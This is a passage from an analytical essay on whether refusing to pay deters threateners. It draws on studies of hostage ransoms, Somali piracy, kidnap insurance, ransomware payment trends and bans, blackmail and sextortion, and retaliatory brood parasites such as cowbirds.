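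Policy may not explain the whole gap. The United States was at war with many of these groups, and some of them killed Americans out of hostility or for propaganda. Jenkins cites a 2015 West Point study by Loertscher and Milton, which found that jihadists executed 47% of American hostages, compared with 12% of other Westerners. They also executed 32% of Britons, although other kidnappers murdered only 6%. But Loertscher and Milton point out that France has a similar reputation among jihadists, and they released French hostages much more often. This suggests that ransoms account for at least part of the difference.

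In 2010, the French government resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. New America reports that 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in its database came after a failed rescue attempt that year. This increase in deaths is poor evidence about the effect of refusal alone, because some of those hostages died during rescue attempts or in reprisals for them, and France went on paying some ransoms.

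Marc Mertes's dissertation *Advancing the knowledge of the terrorist hostage dilemma* (2022) compared individual hostage-takings from recent decades and found that meeting even some of the demands reduced casualties and made a safe release more likely. A government might therefore be able to save hostages without giving terrorists everything they ask for.

Mullen studied 1,004 hostages held for ransom between 1970 and 2013, about a fifth of whom were killed. She used a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of an outcome. Whether someone paid the ransom affected a hostage's chance of being killed more than any other factor she tested. Religious groups weren't more likely than others to kill these hostages, which suggests that the difference between Laster's "kidnapper" and "killer" doesn't depend on whether a group is religious.

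But part of the link between payment and survival may exist because a hostage's chances of survival affect whether a ransom is paid. Families and governments usually can't pay for a hostage who has already been killed, so early deaths are likely to appear in the data as unpaid cases. Kidnappers who intend to release their captives may also negotiate more seriously and be easier to pay. On the other hand, Mullen counts a ransom as unpaid if the database has no record of payment, so secret ransoms would put some released hostages in the unpaid group and make payment look less useful than it was.

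### Brazil and Uruguay

Jenkins and his colleagues at RAND studied two neighbouring countries whose governments responded differently to kidnappings at about the same time. In September 1969, urban guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the American ambassador and demanded the release of 15 prisoners. The government released them, and the guerrillas freed the ambassador. The government gave in again when the Japanese consul general was kidnapped in February 1970. It then released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador, kidnapped in June, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, kidnapped in December.

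In July 1970, Uruguayan gurrillas called the Tupamaros kidnapped Dan Mitrione, an American public safety adviser, and the Brazilian consul general. A week later, they kidnapped an American agricultural adviser. They demanded the release of 150 prisoners. The government refused and began a manhunt. The Tupamaros killed Mitrione. They held the Brazilian consul for six months and released him, reportedly after his family had paid a ransom. In January 1971, with the government still refusing, they kidnapped the British ambassador.

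Brazil's experience fits the claim that concessions encourage kidnappers to try again, but Uruguay's suggests that refusing doesn't necessarily stop them. Kidnappings had declined in both countries by the mid-1970s, which Jenkins attributes mainly to the suppression of the guerrilla groups, often by brutal methods. He says Brazil's guerrillas won every negotiation but were still defeated. Brazil followed each release of prisoners with mass arrests, including about 8,000 around the time of the Swiss ambassador's kidnapping.

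This comparison can't show how many kidnappings Uruguay would have had if it had conceded, or Brazil if it had refused. Demands in Brazil may have risen because success made the guerrillas more ambitious, but the government also arrested more of their comrades after each exchange, so they had more people to ask for. In Uruguay, the Tupamaros carried out many kidnappings for publicity, without making demands, so a refusal to concede couldn't have removed their reason for those.

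Uruguay's refusal was also a less clear signal than it seems. Jenkins writes that the government feared a military coup if it released the prisoners. The United States urged it to negotiate and considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information. A guerrilla who knew this might have concluded that someone would pay next time.

Refusal can shift kidnappings onto other targets, as it did in Argentina. The government refused kidnappers' demands, so guerrillas began kidnapping business executives, whose companies paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Counting only kidnappings of officials could have made the government's policy look successful.

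### How the findings fit together

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest because they measure different things. Brandt and colleagues estimate how concessions affect later kidnappings, while Mertes and Mullen study what happens to people already held. Conceding could save a current hostage but put others at risk of being kidnapped later, so the policy is hard to judge.

A rough calculation can combine the two effects if we assume that policy explains the entire gap in New America's figures for jihadist groups. A government that refuses then loses an average of 0.75 hostages per kidnapping, and one that concedes loses 0.19. Conceding therefore saves 0.56 hostages now, but if the government refuses next time, it loses an average of 0.75 hostages in each further kidnapping that its concession encouraged. Conceding is better only if it leads to fewer than about 0.75 further kidnappings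 (0.56 ÷ 0.75).

Sandler's estimate of one additional kidnapping per concession is above this threshold, so by his figure the government should refuse. An estimate of half an additional kidnapping per concession would favour conceding. If policy explains only part of the gap in survival, the threshold is lower and the case for refusing is stronger. The evidence isn't precise enough to settle whether the government should refuse, and the calculation leaves out what terrorists do with the money. Jenkins notes that denying them funds is a reason to refuse even if refusal doesn't deter anyone.

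The calculation also doesn't predict which country's citizens will be taken hostage next. If kidnappers take any foreigner they can find, a French ransom may endanger Germans and Americans as much as French people. Concessions would then cause more kidnappings without making the citizens of conceding countries more likely victims than anyone else. Loertscher and Milton found little sign that jihadists choose victims by nationality, but they allow that ransoms may encourage groups to expand their operations generally. Such an expansion would reconcile their findings with part of the 2016 study, but it wouldn't support that study's claim that the United States and Britain protected their own citizens by refusing concessions, since that would require kidnappers to treat nationalities differently.

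A government that counts only its own citizens has a reason to pay if most of the extra kidnappings that paying encourages will fall on others. If kidnappers can't tell targets' nationalities apart, refusal deters them only when enough governments refuse together. The G8 countries promised in 2013 not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings* (Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier, 2024) reports that Germany, France and Italy paid millions soon afterwards.

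### Whether kidnappers meet the conditions for deterrence

Terrorists respond to some incentives. Sandler and Arce point out that when American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists quickly moved from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping. But this shows only that they avoid methods that are likely to fail. Refusing a concession deters them only if they wanted it, and many want attention, a shield against bombing or an excuse to kill.

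Jenkins thinks the most important reason American policy may not deter kidnappers is that they are indifferent to it. Kidnappers often direct their demands at other governments or private parties. In 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans, nobody identified the kidnappers, and he thinks most of them were probably criminal gangs looking for cash. Such a gang doesn't care whether the money comes from a government or a family, and American policy has never prevented families from paying.

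Even kidnappers who care about the policy may find it hard to predict. In 1985, hijackers forced an American airliner to land in Lebanon and demanded that Israel release more than 700 prisoners. The United States didn't negotiate with them directly, and its only concession was a promise not to retaliate against Lebanon. But Israel released some prisoners during the crisis, saying the release was unrelated, and 700 more after the last hostages were free. Another group could reasonably conclude that taking Americans hostage worked, even though the United States could say it had kept to its policy.

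Prisoner exchanges cause similar confusion. In 2014, the United States released five Taliban prisoners in return for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl. Jenkins explains that the policy was never meant to rule out exchanges of prisoners of war, and that the United States hadn't designated the Taliban as a terrorist group. A kidnapper elsewhere might not know this distinction, or might see it as an excuse. Israel's reputation for toughness is also misleading, since the country has released thousands of prisoners over the years in exchange for far fewer hostages.

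Public opinion makes future refusals harder to predict too. Mertes and colleagues surveyed 301 Americans, whose average agreement that the government should never concede to terrorists was 4.96 on a scale from 1 to 7. In their later studies, support for concessions rose when people learned about the benefits. A kidnapper who publicises a hostage's suffering may therefore weaken support for a policy that people endorse in general.

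Finally, refusal deters best when carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, and killing a hostage doesn't always do that. A kidnapper who holds several hostages can kill one to put pressure on the others' governments. ISIS could also use executions to attract recruits, so a refusal cost it a ransom but gave it a chance to recruit. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* points out that kidnappers in hiding can kill their hostages and disappear, whereas hostage-takers surrounded in an embassy can't. Governments therefore have more to gain from refusing in a siege than in a kidnapping.

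## Evidence from piracy, ransomware and blackmail over secrets

A group that executes a political hostage may gain recruits, but a pirate who kills his captives can no longer ransom them. Refusing demands should therefore deter people who want only money more than it deters political kidnappers. But these threateners also differ in how much they lose by carrying out a threat and in how much they know about their targets.

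| Threatener | Usual demand | Cost of carrying out the threat | What it knows of the target's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somali pirates | Millions of dollars for a ship and its crew | High, because harming the captives or the ship destroys what the pirates are selling | Owners nearly always pay |
| Kidnappers of an insured employee | As much as the employer seems able to raise | High, for the same reason | Little, because the insurance is secret |
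| Ransomware gangs | A fee for unlocking files or deleting stolen data | Almost nothing | Usually little before the attack |
| Blackmailers with a secret | Money, favours or more compromising material | A risk of arrest, and the loss of their hold over the victim | A great deal if they know the victim, otherwise little |

Earlier, Alice's threshold depended on how much she would lose by punishing a refusal. A ransomware gang can punish a refusal by doing nothing, since the files stay locked, but it has to spend money breaking in before it can demand anything. If each attempt costs K and a victim who gives in pays D, the gang breaks even when a fraction K/D of its victims pay. Refusals can put it out of business only if they push the fraction who pay below K/D.

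### Somali piracy

Somali pirates boarded merchant ships, anchored them off the coast and bargained with the owners. *Pirate Trails* (2013), a study by the World Bank, Interpol and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, counts 179 hijacked ships between 2005 and 2012 and estimates that the ransoms totaled $339 million to $413 million.

If no money came, the pirates usually kept the crew and waited. They seized the cargo ship *Iceberg 1* in March 2010 and held its crew for nearly three years, until forces from the Somali region of Puntland freed them. They held the crew of the fishing vessel *Naham 3* for more than four years. An owner who refused to pay or had no money therefore could not count on the pirates to give up, even though they had to spend money on guarding and feeding the captives.

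Navies sometimes used force instead. In April 2009, American snipers killed three pirates who were holding the captain of the *Maersk Alabama* in a lifeboat. This may have deterred some pirates from attacking Americans, but in February 2011 pirates seized the American yacht *Quest* and killed the four people aboard while the US Navy was negotiating. Force could also disrupt ransom deals made by others. In April 2011, pirates took a ransom for the tanker *Asphalt Venture* but kept seven of its Indian crew because the Indian navy had captured some of their fellow pirates.

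The International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports from ships, recorded a steep decline soon afterwards.

| Year | Attacks by Somali pirates | Ships hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 217 | 47 |
| 2010 | 219 | 49 |
| 2011 | 237 | 28 |
| 2012 | 75 | 14 |
| 2013 | 15 | 2 |

Refusal to pay can't explain the fall in hijackings, because owners were still paying ransoms in 2011, at an average of about $5 million. Naval patrols alone don't explain it well either, since hijackings stayed high for two years after several navies began patrolling in 2008. But the navies became more aggressive, and in May 2012 European helicopters destroyed pirate boats on a Somali beach.

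The spread of armed guards fits the timing better. Guards became common in 2011 and 2012, and in those years pirates hijacked no ships that carried them. Guarded ships may also have been faster or better protected in other ways, so this record may overstate the guards' effect. Still, pirates made far fewer attempts in 2012, as we would expect if they had come to think that most would fail. Guards, patrols and changes on land all came at about the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

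Piracy revived in late 2023, when navies were busy responding to attacks on shipping in the Red Sea. In March 2024, pirates seized the Bangladeshi ship *Abdullah* and released it a month later, reportedly for $5 million. Shipowners had remained willing to pay ransoms, so piracy became attractive again once ships were easier to capture.

### Why one owner pays when all would gain from refusing

Suppose pirates hijack a ship that is worth $50 million to its owner, including the cargo, and demand $5 million. Refusing could cost the owner $45 million more than paying, not counting the crew's lives. A refusal might discourage future hijackings, but most of the benefit would go to other owners. An owner with ten of the 20,000 ships on the route would receive about one two-thousandth of the benefit, so refusing would be in the owner's interest only if it saved the industry more than $90 billion.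 If all the owners counted their gains together, a saving of more than $45 million would be enough.

Suppose deterring future threats has a total benefit B, and the refuser receives a share s of it. Refusing produces a net benefit overall if B is greater than H − D, the extra loss from refusing, but the refuser gains only if sB is greater than H − D. When s is tiny, someone can understand the case for general refusal and still pay.

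The total benefit of stopping piracy was large. *The Welfare Cost of Lawlessness* (Besley, Fetzer and Mueller, 2015) uses shipping contracts to estimate that Somali pirates caused a welfare loss of more than $630 million while making about $120 million in revenue. Shippers could have paid the pirates twice that revenue to stay at home and still been better off, although such an offer would have attracted more pirates.

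Guards avoid part of this problem because they protect the ship that hires them. Pirates who see guards may move on to an unguarded ship, but if they can't tell which ships have guards, the risk of meeting some makes every ship safer.

### How kidnap insurers limit ransoms

In *Kidnap* (2019), Anja Shortland, an economist at King's College London, describes how insurers handle the same problem on land. A small group of insurers, in a market centred on Lloyd's of London, covers companies and wealthy families against kidnapping. They pay ransoms, which ought to encourage kidnappers, so they write their contracts to keep the payments small.

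A family or company with kidnap insurance has to keep the policy secret so that kidnappers don't demand the full insured sum. It must first raise the ransom itself and is reimbursed later, so it really does have trouble finding the money, and its protests are more convincing. The insurer sends a specialist adviser, who typically recommends a low first offer followed by smaller and smaller increases. This pattern suggests to the kidnappers that the money is running out and that holding the hostage longer will cost more than it brings in.

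A worried employer would often rather pay at once. But kidnappers who get a large sum quickly may conclude that they asked for too little and keep the hostage for a second payment. They will also demand more next time, probably from someone else. The employer has little reason to care about those later demands, whereas an insurer with a fifth of the market can expect to bear about a fifth of the cost. Insurers also share advisers and information, so one that regularly overpaid would annoy the others.

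Limiting ransoms deters some kidnappings even if a ransom is eventually paid in every case. Suppose it costs $50,000 to abduct someone and hold them for two months. If the ransom is $500,000, the kidnapper needs a one-in-ten chance of success to break even. If it is $100,000, the kidnapper needs a one-in-two chance. Kidnappers who can operate more cheaply will carry on, so limiting ransoms keeps the trade small but doesn't end it.

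Shortland finds that insured hostages nearly always come home. This doesn't show that bargaining is safer than paying quickly, because insured people also tend to have employers who can pay and have taken precautions. The system also depends on kidnappers wanting repeat business. If a group means to kill its captives, or a government pays it far more than the usual price, the insurers' restraint achieves little.

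### How many ransomware victims pay

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can sell the key. Many gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it, and some no longer use encryption. By most measures, victims have become much more likely to refuse to pay. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that 78.9% of victims paid in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

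Coveware, which advises victims and negotiates for them, found a more gradual decline. *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that 23% of Coveware's clients paid in the third quarter of 2025. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the share had reached a new low by the second quarter of 2026, and that only 15% paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything.

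*The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 people in 17 countries by the security company Sophos, found, however, that 48% of organisations whose data had been encrypted paid, close to the average of the past four years. These organisations had the strongest reason to pay, so the survey suggests that victims who can't use their files may be no more likely to refuse than before. Some of the decline in the other figures could come from a growing number of attacks that don't encrypt anything important.

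The attackers' total income has fallen much less than the share of victims who pay. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026) reports that Chainalysis estimates payments at $820 million for 2025, compared with $892 million for 2024. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to rise to about $900 million as it identifies more payments. Another tracing company, TRM Labs, estimates that payments held steady at about $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026).

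### Whether refusal has reduced ransomware attacks

Attacks haven't fallen along with the share of victims who pay. Chainalysis found that the number of victims claimed by gangs rose by 50% in 2025, so income per claimed attack fell by a third or more. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 2,122 new victims on the gangs' websites that quarter, 12% below the record set in the previous quarter but more than twice the number two years earlier.

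These counts rely on what criminals choose to announce. In *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), Chainalysis warns that some claims are false and that several gangs reposted old victims or copied names from rivals. These extra claims may also exaggerate the sudden drop in its estimate of the share of victims who paid, because they add victims without adding payments. But attacks are unlikely to have fallen sharply while every count of them rose.

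One reason is that attacks have become cheaper. The Record reports that the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, while the median ransom in 2025 was $59,565. If access were the only cost, a gang would break even when one victim in 136 paid. Gangs also pay for staff, servers and money laundering, but a payment rate of 20% could still be far above what they need to break even.

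The gang CL0P shows how attacking more victims can make up for more refusals. It breaks into a widely used piece of software, copies data from everyone who uses it and demands payment from them all. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of over 100 victims paid in its first such campaign, in 2021, and close to 20% of 100 to 150 in early 2023. Later that year, only about 2.5% of 2,000 to 3,000 victims paid, but that was still 50 to 75 payments, more than in either earlier campaign. Coveware recorded no payments among the cases it handled in the 2024 campaign, yet CL0P tried again in 2025, with little success.

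So CL0P didn't stop when the share of victims who paid collapsed, perhaps because it hadn't yet learned that the collapse was permanent. Total payments have recovered before. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* describes a fall from $983 million in 2021 to $567 million in 2022, followed by a record $1.1 billion in 2023, which a gang that quit after 2022 would have missed.

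Refusals have had a clearer effect on how gangs operate. Early gangs only encrypted files. When victims improved their backups, the gangs began stealing data as well, so they could still threaten companies that were able to restore their files. According to Coveware, gangs have since split into two groups. Some attack many small and medium-sized firms and demand less, while others target large companies and spend more on each attack. In one case, the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of the ransom for access to his work computer.

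Others put more pressure on existing victims by contacting their employees and customers, and some have made false emergency calls to send armed police to executives' homes. Coveware expects gangs to return to encryption if data theft keeps bringing in less money. Refusing one kind of threat may therefore lead attackers to choose another that does more harm.

Refusal may still deter attacks. There might have been even more of them if 79% of victims were still paying. But cheaper access, police raids and the break-up of large gangs also affected the numbers, so we can't work out from the trend how many attacks each refusal prevents.

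Most victims probably didn't refuse for the public good. Better backups made refusing cheaper for them. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) finds that business interruption is still the strongest predictor of payment. Refusing can be very expensive where the harm remains large. The casino company MGM refused to pay in 2023 and lost about $100 million. Paying doesn't remove the cost of recovery, which Sophos puts at $1.7 million on average, excluding any ransom.

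### Laws against paying

A ban on payments could solve the problem of the tiny share, because a victim would no longer decide whether to pay based only on its own costs. A ban also commits victims in advance to not paying. The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* describes a North Carolina law that forbids public bodies to pay attackers or communicate with them. A state official explains that the law removes the choice, much as the banks' locked systems removed it from their tellers.

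Florida and Tennessee have also restricted payments by public bodies, but American law generally lets private companies pay, as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2024) explains. The UK government plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and to require other businesses to report any intention to pay. These measures were still proposals when the law firm Goodwin summarised them in *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* (2026).

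There is no good evidence on whether such bans reduce attacks. In 2022, StateScoop called the North Carolina and Florida laws untested, and Government Technology found experts divided about North Carolina's. A fair test would compare attacks on public bodies in these states with attacks in similar states, before and after each law. It would also have to count unreported attacks, since a body that has paid a ransom illegally has reason to hide the attack.

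A local ban may also not deter much, because many gangs attack whatever network they can get into and only then find out whose it is. North Carolina's law can't deter a gang that doesn't check whether a town is in North Carolina. Sophos found that 72% of the state and local governments in its survey paid, so an attacker who knows only that the victim is a local government has good reason to expect payment.

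If attackers do pay attention to the law, a partial ban may send them to victims it doesn't cover. Slaughter and May's *Will you have to report paying a ransom* suggests that private companies outside the British ban could become more attractive targets. Exceptions to a ban can also give attackers a reason to do more damage. A Pennsylvania bill, for example, would have allowed public money for ransoms if the governor declared a disaster emergency.

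### Why paying can't guarantee silence

Someone who pays a ransom can see whether a hostage is released or a decryption key works, but nobody can check that a criminal has deleted every copy of a file. In February 2024, police took over the LockBit gang's systems and found data that victims had paid it to delete. Advisers had often recommended paying because LockBit seemed to have a strong financial interest in keeping its word. But its reputation depended only on what victims could observe, which didn't include whether it kept their data.

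Even an honest blackmailer may not control every copy of the data. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Coveware reports that someone apparently paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group had kept samples and the victims' names, so the victims could still face further demands.

Paying a blackmailer to keep a secret only reduces the chance of exposure, whereas the critical-risk calculation was for a threat that payment removes. Suppose exposure would cost Bob $10,000, and the chance of it is 60% if he refuses and 55% if he pays. Paying lowers his expected loss by $500, so he should refuse a demand for $1,000. He should pay only if the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm, H, is greater than the demand, D.

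The risk of further demands makes paying even worse. A blackmailer loses his hold over the victim if he publishes the secret, but after a payment he still has it and knows that this victim pays. He can repeat the threat next year if the secret would still do as much harm. Coveware warns that a second demand over the same data can take months or even a year to arrive, so an adviser who stops following a case after a few weeks would miss it and think that paying had worked.

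Some victims still pay a lot. The Silent Ransom group calls law firms while posing as technical support, and its members have walked into offices to copy files. In Coveware's data, payments over stolen legal records helped raise the average payment to $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026, while the median fell to $150,000. A law firm may value even a small reduction in the risk of a leak because the secrets belong to its clients.

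### Refusing by revealing the secret

In September 2009, the American television host David Letterman found a package in his car from someone who threatened to reveal his affairs with women on his staff and demanded $2 million. Letterman went to Manhattan prosecutors and helped them catch the blackmailer with a fake cheque. After police arrested Robert Halderman, a CBS News producer, Letterman told his audience about the affairs and the demand. Halderman's lawyer argued that his client had only offered a screenplay for sale, but Halderman pleaded guilty in 2010 and was sentenced to six months in jail.

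Letterman's disclosure left Halderman with nothing to threaten him with. It also meant accepting much of the harm, so disclosure suits people who can withstand exposure, as Letterman did when he kept his programme. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, could also withstand it. In 2019 he published emails in which, he said, the company that owned the *National Enquirer* threatened to print intimate photographs unless he made a false public statement. The company said it had acted lawfully.

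These cases are a poor guide to how refusal usually turns out. We know about them because the targets were famous and chose to speak, whereas people who paid and heard nothing more have no reason to tell anyone. Halderman also had a lot to lose and was easy for the police to find, unlike a blackmailer in another country using a false name.

Research on sextortion, in which someone threatens to share sexual images, covers less powerful victims. Janis Wolak and David Finkelhor surveyed 1,631 victims aged 18 to 25 for *Sextortion* (2016). About 60% had known the perpetrator in person, often as a former partner. A former partner may want the victim back or want revenge, and a policy of refusing to pay won't deter someone who isn't after money.

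Others demand more images, and a victim who complies gives them material for the next threat. In a 2017 survey of 2,097 victims by Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, many who had complied said the threats then became more frequent. The survey can't show how they would have fared if they had refused, and people whose troubles ended quickly may have been less likely to take part. But we would expect this pattern if compliance both reveals a willingness to give in and increases H.

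Criminals who want money can send the same threat to thousands of strangers with almost no effort, so one person's refusal barely affects whether they continue. Refusing may still be that person's best choice, because carrying out the threat earns the criminal nothing and takes time he could spend on someone else. A frightened teenager is unlikely to know this, and victims who have learned it mostly keep quiet out of shame, so the next person threatened can't learn from them.

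## Threats among animals and artificial agents

Pirates, ransomware gangs and their victims are all human, so their behaviour can't show whether threats would work the same way between other agents. Poison frogs, mentioned earlier, are a simple first example of animals that deter attackers without reasoning about them. Their skin stores toxins from the ants and mites they eat, and these toxins harm whatever bites them.

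The frog's poison resembles a threat in that bright colours announce it and a predator suffers only if it attacks. But the frog doesn't decide to poison a predator when bitten, because it would be just as poisonous if nothing ever attacked it. It has no last move at which it could choose not to carry out the threat, so the backward induction that made Alice's threat empty doesn't apply.

The frog is closer to a target with a fixed policy of refusal than to an extortionist. All it gains from a predator that leaves it alone is not being eaten. Its policy also works under much the same conditions as Bob's. Predators must learn or inherit a tendency to avoid such frogs, be able to tell them from edible ones, and be worse off for eating one.

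Harmless frogs can deter predators by evolving the same bright colours as poisonous frogs. Suppose a predator gains 1 from attacking a harmless frog and loses 9 from attacking a poisonous one. On average, it benefits from attacking brightly coloured frogs only if more than 90% of them are harmless, so harmless mimics can become very common before the warning stops working.

Frogs show that deterrence needs neither emotion nor reasoning. They show less about extortion, in which one animal takes something from another and punishes it for resisting.

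### Cuckoos and magpies

Brood parasites are birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave these hosts to raise the young. Many hosts accept the foreign egg, even though they lose some of their own offspring as a result. In 1979, the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that hosts might accept the egg because the parasite would otherwise return and destroy the nest. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis.

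Kuznik (1997), in *Bullies of the Bird World*, describes the first experimental test, which Manuel Soler and his colleagues published in 1995. Between 1990 and 1992, they removed great spotted cuckoo eggs from 29 magpie nests in southern Spain and left them in 28 others. Predators completely destroyed 16 of the 29 nests without cuckoo eggs, but only three of the 28 that kept them. Of the other 13 nests without cuckoo eggs, cuckoos apparently damaged three, crows raided one and nine were untouched.

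Great spotted cuckoo chicks don't push magpie chicks out of the nest, so a magpie that keeps the cuckoo's egg can still raise some of its own young. It could lose them by rejecting the egg.

Other biologists had doubts. Robert Payne, a cuckoo specialist, told Kuznik that people had watched cuckoo nests for a long time without seeing this behaviour. Searches for it among great spotted cuckoos in Israel and common cuckoos in Japan also failed. The Japanese result is less surprising, because common cuckoo chicks throw the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest. A host that will lose its whole brood by accepting a cuckoo egg has no reason to comply, so a parasite would gain nothing by punishing it.

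### Cowbirds and warblers

Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance of parasitic eggs*, report a better controlled experiment. They studied prothonotary warblers in southern Illinois, which accept the eggs of brown-headed cowbirds. The warblers nested in boxes on greased poles, which kept out nearly all climbing predators. In 2002, the researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 50 such nests for another study, and only 60% succeeded, compared with the usual 95% or more.

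The researchers varied the size of the entrance to test whether cowbirds were responsible. Both species could fit through a 44 mm hole, but only warblers could fit through a 32 mm hole. Over four breeding seasons, the researchers followed 182 nests, each belonging to a different pair.

| Treatment of the nest | Nests | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds could return | 46 | 56% |
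| No cowbird egg laid, cowbirds could enter | 72 | 20% |
| Cowbird egg left in place, cowbirds could return | 32 | 6% |
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds then shut out | 16 | 0% |
| Cowbirds shut out from the start | 16 | 0% |

The fourth row makes it unlikely that the warblers destroyed or deserted their own nests because an egg had gone missing. The researchers had removed eggs from those nests too, but every nest survived when cowbirds couldn't get in. House wrens, which sometimes destroy other birds' nests, didn't live in the area. Another 17 nests, begun after the cowbirds had stopped laying for the year, also survived, even though they had large entrances.

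When cowbirds could return, nests that lost their cowbird eggs produced 60% fewer young warblers than nests that kept them. Suppose a pair could raise four young without the cowbird egg and three with it. Ignoring any second nest, the pair would gain by removing the egg only if the risk of losing the whole brood was below one in four, and the risk in the experiment was more than twice that.

The second row shows that cowbirds also destroy nests in which they have never laid. Biologists call this farming, because it makes the hosts start again and gives the cowbird another chance to lay. Farming could also explain part of the gap between 56% and 20%. Cowbirds had certainly found every nest that had contained one of their eggs, but may never have found some of the others. If they destroy any nest they know of that has no cowbird egg in it, they would destroy more of the nests in the first row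 even without intending to punish the hosts. A warbler would have the same reason to keep the egg whether cowbirds were punishing or farming.

Destroying a nest also seems to benefit the cowbird directly. After attacks on 20 pairs that nested again, cowbirds laid eggs in 85% of the new nests, compared with 36% of other nests begun in the same period. A cowbird that destroys a nest may therefore be more like the lender who repossesses a house than like Alice.

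### Hosts that have little to gain by yielding

Cowbirds don't seem to retaliate everywhere. *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (Turner, Hauber and Reichard, 2022) examined records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia from 1990 to 2012. Researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. Juncos were more likely to raise young if the cowbird egg had been removed, and these juncos did about as well as those in nests where no cowbird had laid.

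The removals weren't part of an experiment on retaliation, and nobody removed a junco egg for comparison. Still, if cowbirds had retaliated, the results should have gone the other way. The records include six cases in which cowbirds may have attacked a nest, but some of these nests had never lost a cowbird egg. Turner and colleagues suggest that retaliation may be limited to certain places or a few individual birds.

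The juncos also had little reason to give in, because any young juncos survived in only five of the 46 nests that kept a cowbird egg. In the terms used for Alice's threat, the demand D was nearly as large as the harm H, so a host should resist unless punishment is almost certain. Hoover and Robinson make a similar point about very small hosts. These usually lose all their young when they accept a cowbird, so they have no reason to comply with a threat, even though it can make them worse off.

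American robins and several other species throw cowbird eggs out of their nests. This counts against the idea that cowbirds force hosts across the continent to accept their eggs, but it doesn't show that the hosts' resistance made cowbirds stop retaliating. Cowbirds may never have retaliated against these species, or may have found their nests too hard to monitor.

### When hosts evolve to yield

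*Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2014) answers an obvious objection to the mafia hypothesis by showing how retaliation could evolve even though destroying a nest doesn't bring back the parasite's lost egg. In the paper's basic model, an ordinary parasite whose egg is thrown out moves on to another host. A retaliating parasite destroys the nest and lays again in the host's replacement nest. Some hosts accept the first egg, some accept an egg only after retaliation, and some always reject.

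Suppose an ordinary parasite lays 30 eggs a season and a retaliating one lays 27, because retaliation takes time and energy. The table shows how many of those eggs hosts would raise, according to the model's formulas, if every host that rejected the first egg gave in after retaliation.

| Hosts that accept the first egg | Ordinary parasite | Retaliating parasite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.5 |
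| 50% | 15 | 18 |
| 80% | 24 | 22.5 |
| All | 30 | 27 |

Retaliation benefits a brood parasite until about 68% of hosts accept the first egg. It does not recover the egg the host rejected, but the parasite's next egg survives because the host has changed its behaviour.

This produces a cycle. When few parasites retaliate, hosts do best to reject the first egg. As these hosts become common, retaliation becomes advantageous and spreads. Hosts then do better to accept the first egg and avoid building a second nest. Once most hosts accept, parasites no longer need to retaliate. Parasites that don't retaliate become dominant again, and hosts again do best to reject the first egg.

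Hosts that always reject parasites' eggs do no better than those that give in after one attack, and do worse whenever retaliating parasites are present. Under the model's assumptions, a retaliating parasite destroys every later brood, so a host that never yields to one raises no young. Refusing also wastes the parasite's eggs, but any resulting fall in the number of retaliating parasites would help all hosts, including those that yield. Shipowners face the same public goods problem in deciding whether to pay pirates.

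The Max Planck Society's press release *Fear of the cuckoo mafia* identifies two essential conditions for parasites to benefit from retaliating: hosts must be able to learn, and parasites must return to the same nests. The first condition is puzzling because learning to yield is useful only if some parasites already retaliate. Abou Chakra and colleagues suggest that hosts may first have become able to adjust their behaviour for another reason, such as defence against predators. Their model depends on this ability, so parasites would gain nothing by retaliating against a host that could never change its response.

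The cycle continues if the model also includes farming parasites. In *Host birds only tolerate parasitic cuckoo eggs in their nests when they fear retaliation* (2016), a press release about this later model, Traulsen says that neither side can permanently outsmart the other. The earlier model of human threateners and targets could settle into a state where no one makes threats or one where every target pays, but in the bird models, whenever one pattern of behaviour becomes common, some members of each population do better by changing what they do.

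### Genes that kill cells for losing them

Some bacteria carry a simpler mechanism that resembles extortion. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA separate from a bacterium's main chromosome. Many plasmids have one gene for a long-lasting toxin and another for an antitoxin that breaks down quickly. While the cell has the plasmid, it keeps making antitoxin and stays healthy. If a daughter cell fails to inherit the plasmid, its antitoxin soon runs out, and the remaining toxin kills the cell or stops it growing.

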